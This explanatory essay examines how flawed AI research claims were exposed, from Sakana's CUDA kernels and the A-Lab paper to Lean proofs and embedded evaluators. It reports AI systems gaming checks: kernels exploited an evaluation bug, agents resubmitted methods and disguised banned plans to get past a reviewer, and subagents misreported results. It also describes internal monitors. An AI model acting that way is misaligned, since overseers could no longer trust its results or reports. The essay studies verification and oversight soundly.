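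The formal correction came in 2026, more than two years after the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel". The team removed one compound that it had mistakenly included in the software's training data, then checked the other 40 by hand. It upheld 36 and called four inconclusive, and reviewers examined the new analysis. If the removed compound is also excluded from the targets, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%.

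The correction withdraws the headline claim of novelty but does not accept the critics' view that most of the identifications were wrong. New measurements of the powders might settle that disagreement, though some compounds would require a technique other than ordinary X-ray diffraction.

### Sakana's fast kernels

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced its AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The system writes kernels, small programs that carry out single operations on graphics chips, which run most AI models. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming these chips. A model may run the same few kernels an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel can save a lot of money and electricity.

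Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, explain how the system works. Language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard library for AI programming, into a kernel. They then write variants of it, and the system tests these and shows the best ones to the models as examples for the next round. The team tried this on the 250 tasks of a public test set called KernelBench and measured

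speed-up = time PyTorch needs ÷ time the new kernel needs

In 186 tasks, the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52x. Over all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34x. These gains are modest, but the paper reported speed-ups of 50x or more for a few operations, and the publicity focused on those. Sakana released the best kernels, a dataset of more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, and a website for browsing them.

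Outside programmers ran the code at once. One found that a kernel slowed the work down by a factor of three, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code. He added that Sakana's two benchmark runs had produced "wildly different results", which should have made the team stop and think. On Friday 21 February, day 1, Sakana published a post-mortem admitting the fault.

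In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI described a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compares this to marking one's own homework.

An evaluation of this kind runs the PyTorch version and the new kernel on the same input, then compares their answers and running times. The speed comparison is valid only if the kernel computes its own answer. If the evaluation leaves the correct answer in memory that the kernel can read, the kernel can return that answer with almost no work, pass the check and appear extraordinarily fast.

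A search for the fastest kernel makes such a fault much more likely to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kernel in a thousand gets past the check without doing the work. A programmer who writes a single kernel will almost never run into the problem, but a search that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding such a kernel, which it will then select because it looks the fastest. This can happen without any intention to deceive, although Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated". Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* relays his estimate to Nikkei Asia that the real gains would be closer to 10% to 100%, or at most a doubling of speed.

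Sakana published its full revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. The team ran an updated system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the flawed tasks. These averages come from a new run, so they aren't directly comparable with the medians from February. False speed-ups also distort averages more than medians, since one false 100-fold speed-up among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.5 and barely moves the median.

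In some KernelBench tasks, the correct answers were so close to zero that a wrong answer could fall within the permitted error. Other tasks contained redundant steps that a kernel could skip, or compared the kernel with a needlessly slow PyTorch version. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one size of input. Lange and colleagues found that such loopholes produced false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

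Some of this was public before Sakana's announcement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had reported problems with about 40 KernelBench tasks six days earlier, on 14 February. Sakana's team cites that report in its revision.

Sakana's replacement test set varies the inputs and starting conditions. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this set. The team also used language models to screen kernels for errors before running them. These screens were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so the kernels still had to pass tests on a real chip.

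Readers may now have trouble finding out that anything went wrong. The web address of Sakana AI's original announcement now shows the abstract of the revised paper, with no notice about the February claims. The kernel archive is still in use, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how an outside group used it for comparison in 59 tasks. For each task, the group took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct, checked it for exploits, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed. Anyone else who wants to rely on the archive has to do similar checks.

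### Ten Erdős problems with published solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of which remain unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them, along with any solutions he knows of. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* gives the number of problems on the site as 1,103.

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote on X that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, had identified solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". He also reported significant partial progress on eleven others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made the stronger claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

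Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). On his website, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers by other mathematicians that contained solutions. By 20 October, Weil's post was gone and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim had apologised.

The only thing wrong with the claim was the word "unsolved", so correcting it didn't require finding an error in a proof. The Decoder particularly criticizes Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. The criticism seems fair, since "found" can mean "worked out" or "looked up", and most readers would assume the more exciting meaning.

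The A-Lab team had made much the same mistake as Weil, who took the absence of a solution from Bloom's website as evidence that nobody had solved the problem. The team took a compound's absence from a catalogue as evidence that the compound was new. Both lists recorded only what their compilers knew, so they could leave out existing discoveries.

GPT-5's literature search was still useful, because even a specialist can miss papers that use different terms for the same thing or appear in unrelated journals. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, considers such searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, according to The Decoder.

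A new solution to an Erdős problem needs a correct proof, and the problem must not have been solved before. Weil's claim in October failed the second condition, so the episode also doesn't show that AI systems can't solve open Erdős problems. In February 2026, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, had recently used AI to solve one of the problems, and it mentions no dispute about his solution.

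### A proof that lasted less than a week

The 2026 case also involved OpenAI, but here the fault was in the mathematics. On 5 February, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research problems they had already solved. They kept the solutions encrypted until 14 February. They wanted to see whether AI systems could prove the results without mathematical help from people.

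OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on the day the solutions came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of them had "a high chance of being correct". Scientific American reported that mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February, day 6, the company published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which states that its proof for problem 2 is probably wrong. OpenAI attributed the change of view to the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still considered five proofs likely to be correct, while others were under review.

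This claim was more cautious than the other three, and OpenAI withdrew the faulty part promptly and openly. But its researchers had also sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to clarify some proofs after experts commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that the rules strictly forbade such input, and OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Even the proofs that hold up are therefore weak evidence of what the model can do alone.

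In the organisers' own trials, the AI systems produced a confident proof for every problem, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed, which raised the question of novelty here too.

### Who found the faults, and with what

The table gives the same four dates as for OPERA, STAP and LK-99, as far as they are known.

| | A-Lab | CUDA Engineer | Erdős claim | First Proof, problem 2 |
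|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (day 0) | 29 November 2023 | 20 February 2025 | October 2025 | 14 February 2026 |
| First public doubt | December 2023 at the latest | Day 1 at the latest | Within days | Within days |
| First contrary result | Day 40 at the latest | Day 1 at the latest | Within days | Day 6 at the latest |
| Diagnosis | 8 January 2024 (day 40) | 21 February 2025 (day 1) | Within days | Day 6 at the latest |
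| Formal withdrawal | 2026, corrected paper | September 2025, revised paper | No paper to withdraw; post deleted by 20 October | 20 February 2026 (day 6), company statement |

In all four cases, people outside the producing team raised the problem using material that anyone could examine. Any competent reader could find a fault in code, a proof or a published diffraction pattern. OPERA's critics could not find its fault this way, because it was in a connector in an underground laboratory.

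The CUDA Engineer fits this pattern best. Sakana had released the kernels, and a programmer with a suitable graphics chip could compile one in a minute or so and time it. The Erdős claim was even easier to check, but this had little to do with OpenAI's openness, because Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own website and the papers that contradicted Weil had already been published.

The A-Lab critique required little money but a lot of skilled work. Seven chemists first had to recover numbers from pictures, then went through 43 compounds and wrote 29 pages. If the A-Lab team had released the measurements as plain data files in an obvious place, the critics could have skipped the first step and worked from better data.

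First Proof is the clearest exception to the idea that an easy test corrected these claims. Checking a proof requires following it step by step, and only a few specialists may be able to do that for research-level mathematics. The organisers' own solutions made checking easier, but most new proofs have no existing solution to compare them with. For a second round, held between March and June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert mathematicians to help assess the answers to just ten problems.

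The organizations that produced these results could have caught some of the faults before announcing anything. Sakana had two benchmark runs that gave very different results, OpenAI's staff had the papers that GPT-5 had found, and several of the A-Lab's fitted curves missed some of the strongest peaks in the data. Noticing these problems required no new experiments, but someone had to check the output as skeptically as outsiders did.

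## Whether AI systems can replicate and check one another's results

AI agents can now rerun the code behind many published papers almost without fail and for little money. They are much worse at judging whether research is sound. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes. Mathematics is a partial exception because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, though people still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

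### Three ways to repeat a result

The easiest way to repeat a computational result is to rerun the original code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel et al., 2024) tests whether AI agents can do this, using 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent has to get a paper's code running and answer questions about the output. At the hardest level, it receives only the code, the data and a README file, and must work out which software to install. The team's own agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level in 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported scores at the hardest level of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5. Running the 45 papers it used cost $73 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $32 with GPT-5, or roughly $1.60 and $0.70 per paper.

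By June 2026, the best agents had no room left to improve on this test. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, first corrected the test. They read logs of what agents had done and found errors in 15 tasks. Twenty tasks also allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from an existing output file instead of reproducing the result. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected set, and several others solved 38. Agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. In a small randomised trial with 20 papers, people took less than half as long to reproduce the results when they worked with an agent.

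However, the agents were poor judges of their own success. Five of them passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a person could not use it to decide which reproductions to check.

CORE-Bench also makes the job look easier than it usually is. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark's papers come from CodeOcean, a platform for code that already runs. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even when the data and code are available. An agent passes CORE-Bench by reaching the expected number, but a useful checker must also notice when a published number is wrong. REPRO-Bench is closer to this task. Agents rate the reproducibility of a social-science paper's main findings on a four-point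 scale, and their performance was still low.

A harder way to repeat a result is to write new code from the paper's description. *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on this task with 20 machine-learning papers. The papers' authors helped write marking schemes that split each replication into small yes-or-no requirements, and a language model did the marking. The best agent scored 21% in spring 2025, but models have improved so much since then that this figure is out of date. A cheaper version, Code-Dev, does not run the code (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025), so a program that looks right to the marker can score highly even if it doesn't produce the paper's result.

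The most expensive way is to run the whole experiment again. AI reduces the cost of each kind of check by a different amount.

| Check | What AI makes cheaper | What remains expensive | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Nearly everything | Little, if the data are public | A wrong number among the inputs |
| Reimplementing the method | Writing and debugging the program | Computing time, and details the paper leaves out | An error in data that both programs use |
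| Repeating a large training run or a laboratory experiment | Planning and analysis | Chips, instruments, materials and waiting | An instrument or instruction common to both |

Rerunning OPERA's analysis would have given the same 60-nanosecond early arrival, because the analysis used an outdated value for the fibre delay. Agents could plan a synthesis of LK-99 in minutes, but the ingredients would still need at least 53 hours in a furnace. A large model may take weeks to train on thousands of chips, and having an agent write the training code for free does little to reduce that cost.

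### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Having several AI systems check a result helps most if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared the models in pairs and looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree when they are right.

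One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. A second dataset covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

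Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Getting a second opinion from a rival company's model therefore helps, but perhaps less than a customer would expect.

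The study also found that a model used to judge other models' answers scored weaker models too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The scores were especially inflated for models from the judge's own company.

These figures are limited as evidence about research. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would agree on them more often than chance would predict. The answer keys may also contain mistakes, in which case two strong models that both give the right answer count as agreeing on a wrong one. Spotting a flaw in a paper is a different task from answering an exam question, and the models are now old. But the finding is consistent across the datasets, and it would be surprising if models trained on much the same text had no blind spots in common.

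A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose five AI reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a paper. If they miss them independently, the chance that all five miss a given error is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%

Now suppose that one error in ten is invisible to all of them. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so each must miss about 22% of the remaining errors (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3). The chance that all five miss an error becomes

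0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁵ = 10.05%

| Reviewers (illustrative) | All miss the error, if independent | All miss it, if one error in ten is invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the second and third are useful but the rest add almost nothing. Extra failed replications likewise add little when every laboratory follows the same incomplete instructions. OPERA's short-bunch run had the same limitation because it relied on the same faulty clock as the original measurement. A checker whose mistakes are independent of the reviewers' helps far more. If one who misses half of all errors joins the five reviewers, the share that everybody misses falls from 10% to 5%, which no number of extra reviewers with the shared blind spot could achieve.

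### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker can also fail by reporting errors that aren't there. The SPOT benchmark, released in 2025, tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known one. A few of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, but a researcher would have had to check them all to find out. Newer models have since replaced o3, so these scores don't measure current ability.

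Even a much better checker would produce many false alarms if serious errors are uncommon. Suppose 5 papers in 100 contain a serious error, and a model catches 70% of those but also flags 10% of the sound papers. On average, it will flag 3.5 faulty papers and 9.5 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be false. Using five such models and acting on any warning would reduce the number of missed errors, but together they would flag 41% of the sound papers (1 − 0.9⁵) if their false alarms were independent.

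### Two papers that their graders rejected

More recent evidence on AI reviewers comes from an experiment in which agents wrote papers and then had other AI systems review them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the people who graded their papers had spent months on the same questions.

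The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics chips. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who also thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents abandoned their best ideas too soon. In the tabular-data project, the agent tried six approaches, discarded all of them within fourteen hours after small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". If a replicating agent gives up after a small test, its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that the effect isn't real.

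The AI reviewers did fairly well by comparison. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. However, the AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

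Kirgis and colleagues point out that these rejections don't prove the AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad, because both papers were bad. A program that rejected everything would have done just as well. To measure how often the reviewers wrongly reject good papers, the test would have to include some.

AI checking worked better on narrower questions. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the lead agent found the problem before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues had specifically told the lead agent to double-check such work. These are only the cases the team found in the logs, so the share of such errors that the lead agent caught is unknown.

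The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and two research questions are a small sample. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they acknowledge. But the team published the reviews and most of the logs, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults. Stronger models may do better. Human reviewing is not very consistent either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

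### Ten alignment failures and the evidence of a fix

Agents do better when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave them ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. Five agents, again running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

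For each test of the behaviour, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. A method that achieved 60%, 60% and 10% on three tests would have an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 33%. A zero on any test makes the whole score zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the others.

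Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false success. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions. One further test for each behaviour was hidden from them entirely, in files their user account could not open. On this hidden test, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The improvements mostly persisted when the team tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and when it ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour and judges the result.

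This is much stronger verification than Sakana's CUDA Engineer had at its launch, and it makes a simple scoring exploit an unlikely explanation. But Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, screened the code for rule-breaking and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the Petri conversations. If Claude models share a blind spot, such as one about deception, the researcher, monitor and judge could all have it. Some tests used fixed rules instead of an AI judge, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

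The check for side effects was also loose. A method failed only if the trained model did clearly worse on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and the samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say this check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

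The agents' best methods outscored the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and one attempt each, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only through measurement noise, the top one would still score about 2.6 standard errors above average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and see the agents as a cheap source of candidates for people to refine, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid the researchers.

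A monitor detected cheating by AI agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The training data was meant to raise this same score, so the result is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the results on the hidden tests.

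The method depends on a trustworthy test, which many problems in AI safety lack. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly for this reason, so their success doesn't show that these errors can be avoided on problems without a trustworthy test.

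### What a Lean proof certifies

Machine checking is strongest for formal proofs, because fixed rules replace the reviewer's judgement. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. An AI model may try thousands of faulty arguments, but the kernel will accept only a valid one.

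The first major test was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down and give an infinite speed. It is one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations can break down in this way. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* says the claim covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that the agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 putting it into Lean.

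OpenAI released a 166-page paper and the Lean code. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct, though hardly anyone could learn much from it yet (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) later compared the paper with the code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two do not match. One of the paper's estimates uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that its reasoning still needs ordinary review because Lean has checked only the code.

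They show how this can happen using a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, this factorisation gives −1, but the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

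Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This applies to all possible texts taken together, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore casts little doubt on the theorem. It matters more to anyone who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper, because Lean may not have checked that result as the paper states it.

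In October, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, many but not all of which have Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, the company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. First Proof's second round had 30 mathematicians for ten problems. At that rate, reading all 722 manuscripts would take more than 2,000 mathematicians.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

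Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the announced claim. Much can depend on that check, as with OpenAI's next claim, which is about Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and another Clay problem asks for a proof that it is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles.

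OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the first part of the problem, that the theory exists. Five outside physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to fully understand. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the result a "very important milestone".

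Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, disputes what the proof achieved. He quotes a passage in the official description that excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless further properties, such as the absence of massless particles, are also proved. He argues that OpenAI produced this weak kind. His objection does not depend on a mistake in the code, so running Lean again could not settle it. The Erdős claim of October 2025 went wrong in a similar way, because it misdescribed sound mathematics.

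The most thorough checking so far followed a claim about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The Lean code runs to about 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

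The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Гипотеза Римана* ("The Riemann hypothesis", 2026) that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed on 21 November that the code proves the hypothesis in its accepted form. All 175,187 modules compiled. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including some written separately from Lean's own kernel. Separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug, so using several is a good defence against an error in any one of them. On 22 November, a full recheck with the standard kernel was still running.

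Reports conflict on whether anyone outside the team has confirmed that the statement is the real problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* also said on 22 November that specialists had certified the proof, but three days later the same newspaper wrote that no outsider had reported checking this. The earlier reports are probably right, because iXBT gives details of the communities' joint statement. Neither the certification nor the checks mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted the proof.

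On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. By 25 November nobody outside the team had reported confirming it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

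## Who would see AI-run research, and what would make them doubt it

Anyone with enough computing power can rerun Lean on the proofs that OpenAI has released. Most AI-run research is harder to examine, because companies do much of it internally and publish only part of it. Cheap computation doesn't give people access to the unpublished work, time to look at a claim, or a reason to suspect that it is wrong.

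### What Anthropic discloses about its research

The most detailed public figures on AI-run research inside a company come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from no AI involvement to work without any human in the loop. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at the highest level. On its most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August.

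Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that it used its own models to rate the work. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, that bias affects every rating. The public cannot recalculate the 26% because it cannot see the records. The figure also measures who did the work rather than whether the results were right.

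The company's monitoring doesn't fill that gap. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious. Mint describes both systems as ways of catching threats and worrying behaviour, so an agent that behaves well but reports a wrong result would probably pass.

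One outside group, the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, has seen much more. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

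With this access, METR could include models that Anthropic had not yet released, which made its figure higher than the 1.7 times the company had published earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) was blunter in May, when it wrote that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

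So an outsider with access can correct a company's account within months, but other outsiders can't check the correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader would be useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

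That is a respectable reason, but it hinders correction as much as wanting to hide a mistake would. Endo could reanalyse the STAP data because the authors had deposited them, and seven chemists could rework the A-Lab's diffraction patterns from published plots. But if METR has misread Anthropic's data, only METR and Anthropic can find out.

Redaction is not inevitable. METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions.

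OpenAI has published internal measurements that it could have kept private. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's successive models predict text before any specialised training. The measure is log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8.

Outsiders began questioning the data straight away. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts that it is. He also mentions that the graph could mislead because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, the chunks that models read, after GPT-4. If the new method cuts a passage into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well will score 11% worse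 per token (1 ÷ 0.9), so GPT-4's 0.91 would become 1.01. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4. Outsiders could raise this objection only because OpenAI published the graph.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November some of the evaluators were in place.

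In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the Infobae article, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's critical review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

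| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories but cannot block publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to; Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
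| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One run; narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

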